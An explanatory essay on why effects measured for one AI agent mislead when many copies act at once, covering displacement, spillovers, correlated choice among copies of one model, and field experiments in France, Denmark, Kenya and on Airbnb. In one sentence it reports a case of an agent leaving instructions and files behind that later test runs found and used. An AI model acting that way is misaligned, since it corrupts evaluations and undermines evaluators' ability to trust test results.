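# Why effects measured for one AI agent mislead when many copies act at once

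## What a one-agent estimate leaves out

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as sending job applications, picking a route, bargaining over a price or filing a complaint. To find out whether an agent helps, developers and researchers mostly give it to one user, or to a small share of users, and compare them with people who don't use it. This produces a one-agent estimate, which is the gain to a user when the rest of the world stays the same.

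Anyone deciding whether millions of people should have the agent needs to know how much better off those people are when most of them use it. This effect can differ from the one-agent estimate in size and even in sign, because users share job markets, roads and complaints offices. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. A unit is whatever the experimenter treats or leaves alone, such as a person, a firm or a city, and the treatment here is the agent. Displacement, a term from economics, is interference in which treated units gain by taking from others who compete for the same thing.

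A small example isolates displacement. A hundred equally good applicants compete for 20 jobs. The employer sees nothing but the applications and fills the jobs by a draw in which each applicant's chance is proportional to a weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and so with a chance of 20%. An agent that polishes applications doubles its user's weight. The first applicant to get it has a weight of 2 in a total of 101, and a chance of 20 × 2/101, or 39.6%. With ten users the total weight is 110, which gives each user 36.4% and everyone else 18.2%. With a hundred users the total is 200, and every applicant is back at 20%. (Pulling names from a hat one at a time, with double-sized slips for users, would put the first user at 35.8% instead of 39.6%. The rest of the story would be the same.)

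### The assumption of no interference

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as a comparison of potential outcomes: what would happen to a unit with the treatment, and what would happen to the same unit at the same moment without it. Imbens and Rubin use aspirin as an example in *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook on causal inference. The aspirin's effect is the difference between a person's headache an hour after taking it and the headache that person would have had at that time without it. Nobody can observe both, so experimenters give aspirin to a random subset of a large group and compare the average outcomes of those who got it and those who didn't.

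Writing an applicant's potential outcomes as Y(1) with the agent and Y(0) without it implicitly assumes that other applicants' agents don't affect that applicant's outcome. Without this assumption, each applicant has a potential outcome for every way of assigning agents across the whole group. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, count 2ⁿ potential outcomes for each of n units, which is about 10³⁰ for each of the 100 applicants.

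In 1958, the statistician David Cox stated the requirement that what an experimenter measures on one unit must not depend on which treatments the other units receive. Donald Rubin included this in 1980 as half of what he named the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. (The other half is that the treatment has no hidden versions, such as a stale tablet and a fresh one under the same label.) The blog post *The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA)* quotes both original passages. The standard way to meet Cox's requirement was to separate the units physically. Farm researchers left unfertilised strips, called guard rows, between their plots so that fertiliser from one would not leach into the next.

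Guard rows protect a fertiliser experiment, but they don't help forecast what happens when every farm buys the fertiliser and the price of grain falls. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, made this criticism of the whole literature on treatment effects, which in their view was modelled on drug testing and ignored how programmes affect markets. Imbens and Rubin agree that this is a problem for large programmes. They write that a graduate degree in statistics would have a very different effect on your earnings if everybody your age got one too.

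Evaluations of AI agents often make the same assumption by counting each run as a separate trial. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed sequences of tool calls in pairs, where the earlier run asked a service to store a value and the later run began a fresh task. The earlier run changed the later one's score in 150 of 200 pairs when both used the same stored data, and in none when each had its own storage. These counts follow from the test's design, so they don't show how common the problem is. But it does occur. The paper cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, of an agent that left behind instructions and files that later test runs found and used. The usual remedy is to isolate the runs, which serves the same purpose as a guard row. This gives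 a clean estimate for one agent, but it leaves out the effects agents will have on each other in the job market, where they won't be isolated.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Describing what happens at scale takes notation that keeps track of how many others have the agent. Let s be the share treated, from 0 to 1. Let Y(1, s) be the average outcome of people who have the agent when a share s of the population has it, and Y(0, s) the average outcome of people who lack it at that same share. Three quantities follow:

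- the direct effect, D(s) = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), the gap between users and non-users at a given share;
- the spillover effect on the untreated, S(s) = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), the change that other people's agents make to someone without one;
- the total effect, T = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the average outcome when everyone has the agent minus the average when no one does.

The notation replaces 10³⁰ outcomes with two curves, which requires the further assumption that only the fraction of people with the agent matters, not which people have it. Athey and Imbens, in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), call this assumption widely used and note that unbiased estimates are hard to get without it. It holds exactly for the 100 applicants, because every user's weight is 2. It would fail if the agent tripled some users' weights and left others' unchanged.

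At share s, the average outcome of the whole population is s × Y(1, s) + (1 − s) × Y(0, s). Rearranged, that is Y(0, s) + s × D(s). Subtracting Y(0, 0), the average in a world without the agent, gives

average change at share s = s × D(s) + S(s).

In words: the direct effect, counted only for the people who have the agent, plus the spillover that reaches everyone. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) contains the same decomposition for a comparison of any two shares, such as vaccinating 40% or 80% of a community. At s = 1 the formula becomes T = D(1) + S(1), where S(1) describes a single hold-out among users. (Many statisticians call the average change the "overall effect" and use "total effect" for one person's own treatment and spillover combined. When the comparison is between everyone and no one, the two coincide.)

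The definition doesn't specify whose outcomes to average. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) considers online platforms where people and AI-run accounts mix, and defines the total effect as an average over the people only. For an agent that applies for jobs, the average should likewise be over all applicants, whether or not they use an agent.

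In the job example, the direct effect D(s) is 20/(1 + s) percentage points and the spillover S(s) is −20s/(1 + s), so s × D(s) + S(s) is zero at every share s.

| Applicants using the agent | Chance with it | Chance without it | Direct effect (points) | Spillover effect on non-users (points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 19.8% | 19.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 18.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
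| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3 | −6.7 | 0 |
| 90 | 21.1% | 10.5% | 10.5 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 99 | 20.1% | 10.1% | 10.1 | −9.9 | 0 |

Suppose an ordinary randomised test gives the agent to ten applicants chosen by lot and compares their success with that of the other 90. Over enough rounds, the test will show a benefit of 18 points, even though the total effect is zero. More data would only narrow the margin of error around 18.

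Only 16.4 of the 18 points are a gain for users, who went from 20% to 36.4%. The remaining 1.8 points are the control group's loss, which the comparison counts as part of the agent's benefit. The loss is even harder to see when there is only one user. Each of the other 99 applicants loses a fifth of a percentage point, which no trial would detect, but together their losses equal the user's entire gain.

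*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) describes how randomisation hides a harm of this kind. A subsidy that brings more applicants to a university with a fixed number of places raises the admission cutoff for everybody. Because the higher cutoff affects treated and untreated applicants equally, it drops out when the analyst subtracts one group's results from the other's. Among the 100 job applicants, the shared harm comes from the total weight, which rises from 100 to 110 for both users and non-users. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers also show that an analyst who knows the market's allocation rule can work out the effect of a small policy change from data on the existing market. They state that their method does not cover large changes, and going from 10% to 100% adoption is a large change.

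Hu and colleagues find a similar limit using statistics. They prove that the direct effect plus the summed effect of one unit's treatment on all the others equals the effect of raising the share treated very slightly. When ten of the 100 applicants use the agent, an eleventh who takes it up gains about 18 points and the other 99 lose the same amount in total, so a slight increase in the share of users would not change the average outcome. In their illustrations, though, both effects can vary with the share treated and even change sign. They warn that data from a population with 30% immunised would probably not be enough to estimate the average outcome at 50%. That would require a model of how the disease spreads, or different data.

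Modelling spillovers is a serious option. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) endorses Spiegelman's view that they are no longer hard to model, but concedes that the data alone do not settle the answer, so the analyst has to bring in prior assumptions. Different data can come from two-stage randomisation, which varies the share treated across markets, or from treating whole markets (cluster randomisation) or whole periods (switchbacks).

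In the bottom row of the table, where 99 applicants use the agent, the hundredth has a 10% chance without it and 20% with it. Each applicant therefore does better with the agent, whatever share of the others use it, even though the applicants as a group gain nothing. If the agent costs $50 per user and everyone adopts it, everyone ends up $50 poorer. The one-agent estimate is a decent guide to how many people will adopt the agent, but a bad one to how much they will benefit.

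Interference can also make a one-agent estimate too low. The gap between the total effect and the direct effect at share s is S(1) + D(1) − D(s). It is positive when other people's agents help those without one, unless the agent's own advantage shrinks by even more as use spreads. The teaching notebook *Interference and Spillovers* simulates 140 work teams in which training adds 1.5 to a worker's output and having all their teammates trained adds another 2.2 to it. Randomising individual workers gives an estimate of about 1.5, but training everybody adds 3.7. Vaccination is the classic real example. The last unvaccinated person in a fully protected town gains nothing from a perfect vaccine, so a trial there would find no effect even though the vaccine had ended the epidemic. A one-agent estimate would likewise be too low for an AI agent that got sellers to fix faulty products for all customers,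 not just the one who complained.

### How scale changes an effect

In the job example, the agents' effects on others come from competition for a fixed number of places. This is the easiest case to reason about because the gains and losses must cancel. Real markets rarely have such a strict limit. Hu and colleagues give the example of housing vouchers, which help their holders buy homes but crowd out other buyers. The overall change in home ownership is the sum of these two effects. If builders respond to the extra demand, the losses to other buyers only partly offset the holders' gains.

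Congestion can more than cancel the gain measured for one agent. Each extra user of a road or server slows all the others, so the average outcome can fall below its starting level. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) observed groups of 50 agents crowding one road and leaving the alternative nearly empty.

Some of an agent's benefit to its user depends on what other people infer from the agent's work. A careful letter is evidence of effort only if writing one takes effort. Once every applicant has an agent to write one, an employer learns nothing from it, and the advantage it gave should disappear. This loss may not show up in the outcome the experimenter tracks, because the 20 jobs still go to 20 people and the average chance of getting one is still 20%. But if the old letters had helped the employer find better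 candidates, the employer now hires worse ones, and good applicants lose a way to stand out.

Prices and rules also respond. Heckman and colleagues estimated this equilibrium response with a model of the US economy fitted to the mid-1980s. They simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy for college tuition, paid for by a tax. With wages held fixed, as the usual evaluation assumes, college attendance rose by 5.3%. When they let wages adjust, it rose by only 0.46%, because the young people in the model foresaw that more graduates would mean a smaller wage premium for a degree. These results come from a model and depend on how far ahead people look. When Heckman and colleagues made the students short-sighted, the early response was much closer to the fixed-wage figure. Similarly, a six-week pilot of AI agents will miss an equilibrium response that takes years to arrive, however many people take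 part.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) applies the same idea directly to AI agents, in a freight market where language models choose for the shippers and prices, capacities and ratings react to those choices. The agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether their choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

### What copies of one model add

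The applicants' agents in the job example don't have to resemble one another. A hundred different programs acting independently would produce the same table as long as each doubled its user's weight, because interference comes from shared stakes. Copies of one model add a separate problem, correlated choice. Agents built on the same model, or given the same input, tend to choose alike, so their errors and moves do not cancel out. This can happen without any interference. For example, if 10,000 copies of a tax assistant all misread the same rule, one user's overpayment does not affect the other users. The problem is worst when interference and correlated choice occur together and the outcome depends on how many agents make the same move at once.

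Suppose N agents each decide whether to send a request to server A or server B, and each picks A with probability p. The expected number at A is Np, whether or not the agents think alike. The spread around that number is another matter. A single agent's choice has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N such terms plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and if any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p). Adding up,

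variance of total demand = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 10,000 independent agents and p = 0.5, the variance is 2,500 and the standard deviation is 50. If ρ is 0.01 instead, the last factor is about 101 and the standard deviation rises to about 500. With a correlation this small, two agents make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

A tenfold increase in spread does more harm when a resource has a hard limit than when it slows down gradually. If each server has a capacity of 5,200 requests, independent agents will overload one of them less than once in 10,000 rounds. With ρ = 0.01, and assuming the total has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an overload happens in about seven rounds out of ten. If each server instead slows down in proportion to its load, the same correlation raises the average delay by only about 1%.

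A one-agent test cannot detect any of this, because ρ is a property of pairs of agents. A small pilot is hardly better. A correlation of 0.01 widens the spread by 41% with a hundred agents, but by only 4% with ten, which would be too little to distinguish from noise.

Measured correlations between language models are far above 0.01, at least for errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of two agents on the same model answering the same 50 questions. By the algebra above, ten such agents carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. In the study, a market of ten was no more accurate than one agent alone. Across four model families the correlation was still 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and colleagues (2026)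 studied choices rather than errors in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They found that language models chose much more alike than people did, even when nothing rewarded agreement, and that people were far better at making different choices when doing so was rewarded.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline for how independent models would behave, or a different set of models and questions. Two models that both get the easy questions right agree for a reason unrelated to shared code. The reason doesn't change the load on a server, but it does affect whether a more varied set of models would reduce that load.

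Even an algorithm that beats every alternative available to each decision maker can lower welfare when many of them adopt it, because they then all make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in 2021, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* recounts.

Identical programs do not always make the same choice, though. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents with small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, identical agents that each flipped their own coin produced the least overload. Identical agents that also learned from their results could herd, and they did worst. With more room, varied agents that learned did best. Johnson set the coin's odds to match the capacity, which is a large advantage because a device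 in the field would have no information about the capacity or the number of rivals.

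## Job placement in France: gains taken from other job seekers

The hundred applicants competed for a fixed number of jobs. Real employers may hire more people when good candidates become easier to find, so the amount of displacement has to be measured. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, measured it for a French programme that gave unemployed graduates intensive help with finding work. The help came from people, but like an AI agent that applies for jobs, it made some job seekers better at searching while their competitors searched as before.

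The French labour ministry paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of work for six months, or for 12 of the past 18. A caseworker met each client at least once a week, looked for suitable openings and arranged workshops on CVs and interviews. Crépon and colleagues reported in slides from March 2012 that each caseworker had 30 clients, compared with 120 in the public service. An agency could earn up to €1,600–2,100 per client. It received 25% of this at enrolment, 40% when the client signed a contract for more than six months, and the rest if the client still had a job six months later.

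The experiment randomised in two stages. The researchers treated the areas of 235 public employment offices as separate labour markets and sorted them into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly decided which area would offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible job seekers. Each month, they randomly picked each area's assigned share of newly eligible people and passed their names to the agency. Everyone else kept the ordinary public service.

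Only 35% of those who got the offer enrolled, partly because the unemployment register was out of date and many people on it already had jobs. The main results therefore cover the 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months later and did not report having had a job at the start.

### What each comparison measures

Crépon and colleagues, in the discussion paper that came out a month before the journal article, compare three groups. One is the people who got the offer. Another is the eligible people in the same areas who did not. The last is everyone eligible in the 0% areas, whom the paper calls the "super control" group. A single regression handles all three:

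outcome = α + β × (offered counselling) + δ × (lives in an area with the programme) + controls.

Both terms are zero for someone in a 0% area. Someone in a programme area without an offer gets δ, so δ is the spillover effect on the untreated. Someone with an offer gets β + δ, so β is the direct effect.

The table gives the results at eight months in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A "long-term job" is one with a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months.

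| Comparison | What it measures | Fixed-term contract of 6+ months | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer vs no offer, in programme areas | Direct effect (β) | +2.3 (0.8) | +2.5 (1.2) |
| No offer in programme areas vs 0% areas | Spillover effect (δ) | −1.3 (0.9) | −2.1 (1.3) |
| Offer vs 0% areas | Sum of the two (β + δ) | +1.0 (0.8) | +0.3 (1.1) |

In the 0% areas, 37.6% of job seekers had a long-term job after eight months. In programme areas, the estimates imply a figure of about 35.5% for people who got no offer and about 38% for people who got one. So most of the gap between these two groups comes from people without an offer doing worse than they would have if there had been no programme.

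An ordinary trial, which randomises people within each employment office, would have found only the 2.5-point gap and could not have shown how much of it came from the control group's loss. Only the 0% areas show what would have happened without the programme. Extrapolating to zero from the 25%, 50% and 75% areas would require knowing how displacement changes with the share of job seekers treated, and the experiment was too small to show that.

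The researchers also ran the simplest comparison, between everyone with an offer and everyone without one, wherever they lived. The estimated effect on long-term jobs was 1.5 points (standard error 1.0), lower than 2.5 because some of the comparison group lived in the 0% areas, where the programme had not displaced them. The measured effect of a programme can therefore depend on where its control group lives.

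Earlier studies had compared untreated people across areas. A study of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people found no significant spillovers, while a study of a Danish job-search programme found hints of large negative ones. But neither had randomised how many people in each area got help, so any differences between areas might have had other causes.

The net effect of 0.3 points is an average over people who took up the offer and people who didn't. Among the unemployed, 43% enrolled. The paper estimates that enrolling raised their chance of a long-term job by 3.6 points (2.2) compared with the 0% areas. The other 57% got no counselling and, if displacement affected them as much as everyone else, lost 2.1 points. The weighted average is 0.43 × 3.6 − 0.57 × 2.1, or about 0.3. A trial that pushed nearly everyone to enrol would overstate the benefit of a voluntary programme, even after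 its result was scaled down for lower take-up, because it would leave out the losses of those who decline.

### Who lost, and for how long

The gains did not last. The direct effect on long-term jobs fell from 2.5 points at eight months to 1.0 (1.2) at twelve and −1.4 (1.2) at twenty. The spillover also disappeared, measuring −0.1 (1.4) at twelve months and −0.4 (1.3) at twenty. By then, more than half of the control group had long-term jobs. The programme seems to have helped some graduates find work a few months sooner and to have made others wait longer. There was no sign that a first contract led to a better one, which the ministry had hoped would happen.

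Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce, as Crépon and colleagues had expected from their model of the labour market. In the standard model, firms open more vacancies when job seekers search more effectively, so nobody loses out. Crépon and colleagues instead assume that each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before, so firms open too few vacancies to prevent displacement. The shortfall is largest in a slump, when firms want few workers and more effective searching does little to raise employment.

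To test this, they looked separately at people in areas with above-median unemployment who entered the experiment between April and July 2008, and were therefore looking for work as the recession began. For this group, the spillover on long-term jobs was −7.7 points (3.0) and the direct effect was +6.6 (2.3). For everyone else, the figures were −0.9 (1.4) and +1.5 (1.3). An ordinary trial would have made counselling look most effective in the slump, even though that was when it displaced the most people.

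The model also predicts more displacement in occupations where graduates compete mainly with each other, such as psychology and university lecturing. In the quarter of jobs sought with the highest share of graduates among young job seekers, the spillover on fixed-term contracts was −4.0 points (2.1), which cancelled a direct effect of the same size. But the spillover on all long-term jobs was only −0.5 (2.3), so only one of the two outcomes supports the prediction.

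Displacement was larger for men (−4.3 points, standard error 2.0) than for women (−1.0, standard error 1.8). Nobody had predicted this difference, and the researchers have no solid explanation for it. The difference is not much bigger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

### How firm the result is

The spillover estimate of −2.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −4.6 to +0.4, which includes zero. If displacement is real, it should grow with the share treated. It appears to for long-term jobs, where the estimates are −1.2, −2.6 and −3.9 points in areas with 25%, 50% and 75% treated. But their standard errors range from 1.5 to 2.5 points, and a statistical test cannot rule out that all three effects are equal, or that all are zero. Fixed-term contracts show no such pattern.

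The experiment had little power to detect differences between areas because its percentages applied only to eligible graduates, who made up on average just 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of job. Moving from a 25% area to a 75% area therefore raised the share of competitors offered counselling by only 9.5 points. With 35% take-up, even the "100%" areas had only about 7% of young job seekers in counselling. The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if nearly all of them had it.

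Pooling the areas gives more precision, but people with an offer came mostly from high-share areas and people without one mostly from low-share areas, so β compares groups that faced different amounts of competition. A simpler check is to compare the 100% areas directly with the 0% areas, which gives the total effect on eligible graduates of offering help to all of them. The estimates, +2.5 points (1.0) for fixed-term contracts and +2.0 (1.4) for long-term jobs, look better than the pooled result. But they cover only eligible graduates. The other four fifths of young job seekers were not in the survey, so any jobs they lost to graduates would not show up.

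The article's abstract concludes that the programme seems to have had "very little net benefits". In the calculation behind this, 36 of every 1,000 people who enrolled found a long-term job within eight months because of the programme. The same areas had about 2,300 untreated eligible people for every 1,000 enrolled, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them comes to 48 jobs. On these figures, the programme led to a net loss of 12 jobs. Ignoring the spillover would have given a gain of 57 jobs. At an extra cost of €585 per person enrolled, that is about €10,000 to get one person into work roughly four months earlier.

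Crépon and colleagues warn against reading the estimate of −12 jobs as evidence of a net loss. If the errors in the two underlying estimates are independent, the margin is about 70 jobs in each direction, a range that includes large losses as well as a gain about as big as the 57 jobs in the naive count. The result also depended on the choice of outcome. In the March 2012 slides, which used fixed-term contracts and a smaller sample, the jobs gained were about twice the jobs lost. The later paper counts durable jobs of every kind, on the reasonable argument that these are what matter for welfare, but the headline result changed with the measure.

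So "very little net benefit" fairly describes the best estimate, but the experiment did not establish that the benefit was zero. Counselling probably did help the people who took it up find work sooner. It is safer to conclude that an ordinary trial would have overstated the programme's benefit to graduates as a group, by an amount that is hard to estimate precisely.

### Automated advice in Denmark

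Caseworkers are expensive, which limits how many people can have one. Automated advice costs almost nothing per extra user, so an employment agency can give it to everybody. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested what happens as the share of users grows. They worked with the website of the Danish employment agency, which everyone on unemployment benefit has to visit at least once a week. In March 2019, they randomly assigned all 92,098 recipients to see one of four versions of their personal page:

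- the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations they had said they wanted;
- up to three other occupations that might suit them, which an algorithm chose from the moves that unemployed Danes had recently made;
- both of these;
- only general information about the website.

The researchers also randomly chose what share of job seekers in each municipality got advice: none in 10 municipalities, 60% in 44, and 90% in the other 44. Because people look for work across municipal borders, they calculated the share who got advice in each municipality and its neighbours combined. This share ranged from 10% to 91%.

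The advice seemed to do little when the researchers did not account for these shares. Vacancy counts raised hours worked over the following year by 2.2%, occupation suggestions had a small effect that faded, and the combination had no detectable effect. The results changed when the researchers grouped regions by the share of people treated. The table shows how many more hours treated people worked over the year than untreated people in the same type of region, calculated from the paper's coefficients. The average number of hours worked was 779.

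| Share of local job seekers treated | Occupation suggestions | Vacancy counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +76 | +73 | +52 |
| 50–75% | +3 | +20 | +4 |
| Over 75% | −13 | −6 | −10 |

The standard errors in the top row are between 16 and 23 hours, so these gains are clearly different from zero. A pilot in a few places would have shown almost 10% more work from either kind of advice on its own, but a full roll-out would have produced roughly no increase.

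Unlike in France, the losses in Denmark fell on the treated job seekers. They lost their advantage as more of their neighbours got advice, while untreated job seekers did no worse and may have done slightly better. By August 2023, Altmann and colleagues had concluded that a full roll-out could not improve the job prospects of all unemployed people in this setting, and that policymakers would have to choose whom to advise.

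The paper's explanation is that treated job seekers competed with each other. People with similar profiles got similar advice and applied for the same vacancies, which is correlated choice caused by a shared input. Application records partly support this. Where few people got advice, those who did applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than untreated people did, and this advantage disappeared where most people got advice. But the coefficients suggest that it disappeared mainly because untreated people faced less competition, not because treated people faced more. The records are therefore at least as consistent with job seekers spreading out as with their crowding into the same vacancies.

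The size of the gains in the top row is also open to doubt. Occupation suggestions shifted only about one application in 160 towards the suggested occupations in the first four weeks, which seems too little to produce 10% more work. Nearly all the treated people in low-share regions must also have lived next to one of the ten untreated municipalities, since the share was at least 60% everywhere else. If those places were unusual, the result would be too. The researchers checked this with people who had been unemployed a year before the experiment, and found no significant link between how much those people went on to work and the share of job seekers later treated in their region. Finally, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the same researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor, puts the gains at "more than 5%", while the January 2023 paper puts them at 8.5–9.5% for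 either kind of advice alone. In both, the gains disappear when more than 75% of job seekers get the advice.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, found large positive effects on finding a stable job when a search platform suggested occupations to long-term unemployed people. The Danish researchers also favour such targeted advice. But their results suggest that the gain per person could be much smaller if an agency offered it to all job seekers.

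### Cash in Kenya: spillovers that helped

Spillovers can also be positive. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 that the charity GiveDirectly made to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. (One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity and has chaired its board.) The payments exceeded 15% of a year's economic output in the villages that received them.

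Critics of such programmes worry that the extra money will raise prices and leave the neighbours poorer. To test this, the researchers randomised at two levels, as in France and Denmark. They divided the area's 653 villages into 68 clusters and randomly chose whether one third or two thirds of the villages in each cluster would get the payments. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a simple marker of poverty, received the money.

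Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have. Recipients' own gain was about the same, so comparing the two groups' gains would have suggested the money made almost no difference. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. The researchers estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

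The recipients spent much of their money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages. These businesses could serve more customers without hiring many more people or buying more equipment, probably because they had been partly idle. They averaged only 1.9 customers an hour. The Kenyan payments brought in new demand, whereas the French counselling had sent better-prepared applicants to firms that had no more work to offer than before. The payments also came from donors outside the region. If the villages had paid for them through taxes, the neighbours would presumably have gained much less.

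The positive spillovers also crossed village boundaries. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, and local businesses' revenue depended largely on how much money reached the surrounding area, not only on whether their own village received any. A trial that only compared treated villages with untreated ones would have counted the untreated villages' gains as part of the baseline and so underestimated the programme's effect.

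## Online marketplaces: experiments when sellers compete for the same buyers

The French experiment could compare 235 separate labour markets. A company such as Airbnb, where hosts rent out rooms and homes, instead runs one large market in which a traveller can compare almost any two listings in a city. It also wants answers within days. It usually runs an A/B test, changing something for a random half of the listings and comparing their bookings with those of the other half.

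Comparing treated and control listings counts some bookings twice. Suppose 200 identical listings share 100 bookings, and the site puts a badge on half the listings. If the badge moves ten guests from plain listings to badged ones, the badged group gets 60 bookings and the plain group gets 40. The difference is 20 because each guest who switched counts as both a gain for the badged group and a loss for the plain group. The site still has 100 bookings, and would have 100 if every listing had a badge.

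The error can be large. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an auction experiment whose estimate was wrong by a factor of two, and a simulated change to a site's search and recommendations whose effect was overestimated by 50%.

### The Airbnb fee experiment

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured the error by running one test in two ways at the same time. The test changed the fee that Airbnb adds to the host's price. For six days in March 2019, treated listings carried a higher fee than usual and control listings a lower one. About 2.6 million listings took part. (Two of the five researchers were Airbnb employees when the paper came out, and the company had the right to review it.)

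The researchers first had to work out which listings compete. They collected the sequences of listings that people viewed in a single search session and trained a model to place each listing in a 16-dimensional space, with listings that people tend to view together close to each other. An algorithm then repeatedly split the listings in two until each cluster had at most 1,000, which produced about 7,900 clusters.

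They randomly picked a quarter of the clusters for individual randomisation, where a separate coin flip set the fee for each listing. In the remaining clusters, one coin flip set the fee for the whole cluster. A cluster could therefore have none, about half or all of its listings at the higher fee. This design is similar to the two-stage randomisation used in France.

With individual randomisation, the higher fee appeared to cost 0.345 bookings per listing. With cluster randomisation, it cost 0.277. The gap of 0.068 is 19.76% of the individual-level estimate, with a 95% margin of about nine percentage points either way. (The researchers multiplied all bookings by an undisclosed constant to protect Airbnb's data, so only the percentage has a plain meaning.)

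The gap probably arose because guests switched between listings. A guest who sees an expensive listing next to a cheaper one can take the cheaper one, but loses this option when every fee goes up. Hosts probably contributed less by reacting to each other's prices, because only about 21% of them had looked at another listing in their own area in the month before the test.

The 20% is a lower bound, because some guests compare listings from different clusters. In the paper's linear model, β is the effect of raising a listing's own fee, and γ, which has the opposite sign, is the effect of raising all its competitors' fees. The total effect is β + γ. Under individual randomisation, treated and control listings have the same share of treated competitors on average, so the comparison gives β alone. If a cluster contains a fraction q of each listing's competitors, cluster randomisation gives β +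 qγ. The true value of q is unknown, but if it were a half, the total effect would be a loss of 0.209 bookings, and interference would make up 39% of the individual-level estimate. Clustering reduced the estimate more in areas where the clusters matched people's browsing better (by 26%, compared with 15% elsewhere), but this difference was not statistically significant.

Clustering reduces precision because outcomes for listings in the same cluster tend to rise and fall together. The two estimates had almost the same standard error, 0.013 for individual randomisation and 0.012 for cluster randomisation, even though the clustered part of the experiment had three times as many listings. Clustering therefore needed roughly two and a half times as many listings for the same precision. An earlier Airbnb experiment with a smaller price change could not detect interference, despite a sample in the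 millions.

With hundreds of thousands of listings, the individual-level test gives a precise but wrong estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.37, well away from the cluster estimate of 0.277. Noise matters more in a small test. If we take the cluster estimate as the truth and scale the standard errors to the sample size, individual randomisation has a smaller average squared error than cluster randomisation in tests with fewer than roughly 40,000 listings.

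Holtz and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, clustering never increases the bias, even with poor clusters, as long as the change pushes demand for every treated listing in the same direction. Their proof does not cover a pricing tool that raises some prices and lowers others. The right clusters also depend on the source of the interference. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026), a paper from Airbnb, covers features for hosts who work together, so its design randomises whole networks of collaborators instead of groups of rivals. This design has the same trade-off between bias and variance.

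### Switching the whole market on and off

In a switchback experiment, the company randomizes periods of time instead of clusters. In each period, either the whole market gets the treatment or none of it does, so treated listings can't take bookings from untreated ones. The design assumes that the treatment in one period doesn't affect what happens in later ones.

This assumption fails when effects carry over. Suppose a feature raises bookings, but 30% of the increase arrives one period late. If a coin flip decides whether each period is treated, the late bookings fall equally often in treated and untreated periods and cancel out, so the estimate is 70% of the true effect. If the company alternates between treated and untreated periods, every late booking falls in an untreated period. Treated periods then get 70% of the effect and untreated periods get 30%, so the estimate is 40% of the true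 effect.

Longer periods reduce carry-over, but they leave fewer periods to compare. Demand also changes over time for reasons unrelated to the test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) give the example of umbrella sales in a rainy season in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Switchbacks work best in markets that clear quickly. Airbnb's guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, so a fee that kept changing would confuse them and spoil the comparison.

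### Randomising buyers, sellers or both

Many features can be tested on buyers instead of sellers. Johari and colleagues show that the better choice depends on which side of the market is scarce. In their model, buyers arrive one after another and choose among the available listings, and each booking makes a listing unavailable for a while.

Suppose first that customers are scarce, so nearly every listing is free when a visitor arrives. Each visitor either books one listing or leaves, and the probability of each outcome is proportional to its weight. The listings have a combined weight of 1 and leaving also has a weight of 1, so half of visitors book. Better photographs double a listing's weight, so if every listing had them, two thirds of visitors would book. The total effect of better photographs is to raise the share of visitors who book by 16.7 percentage points.

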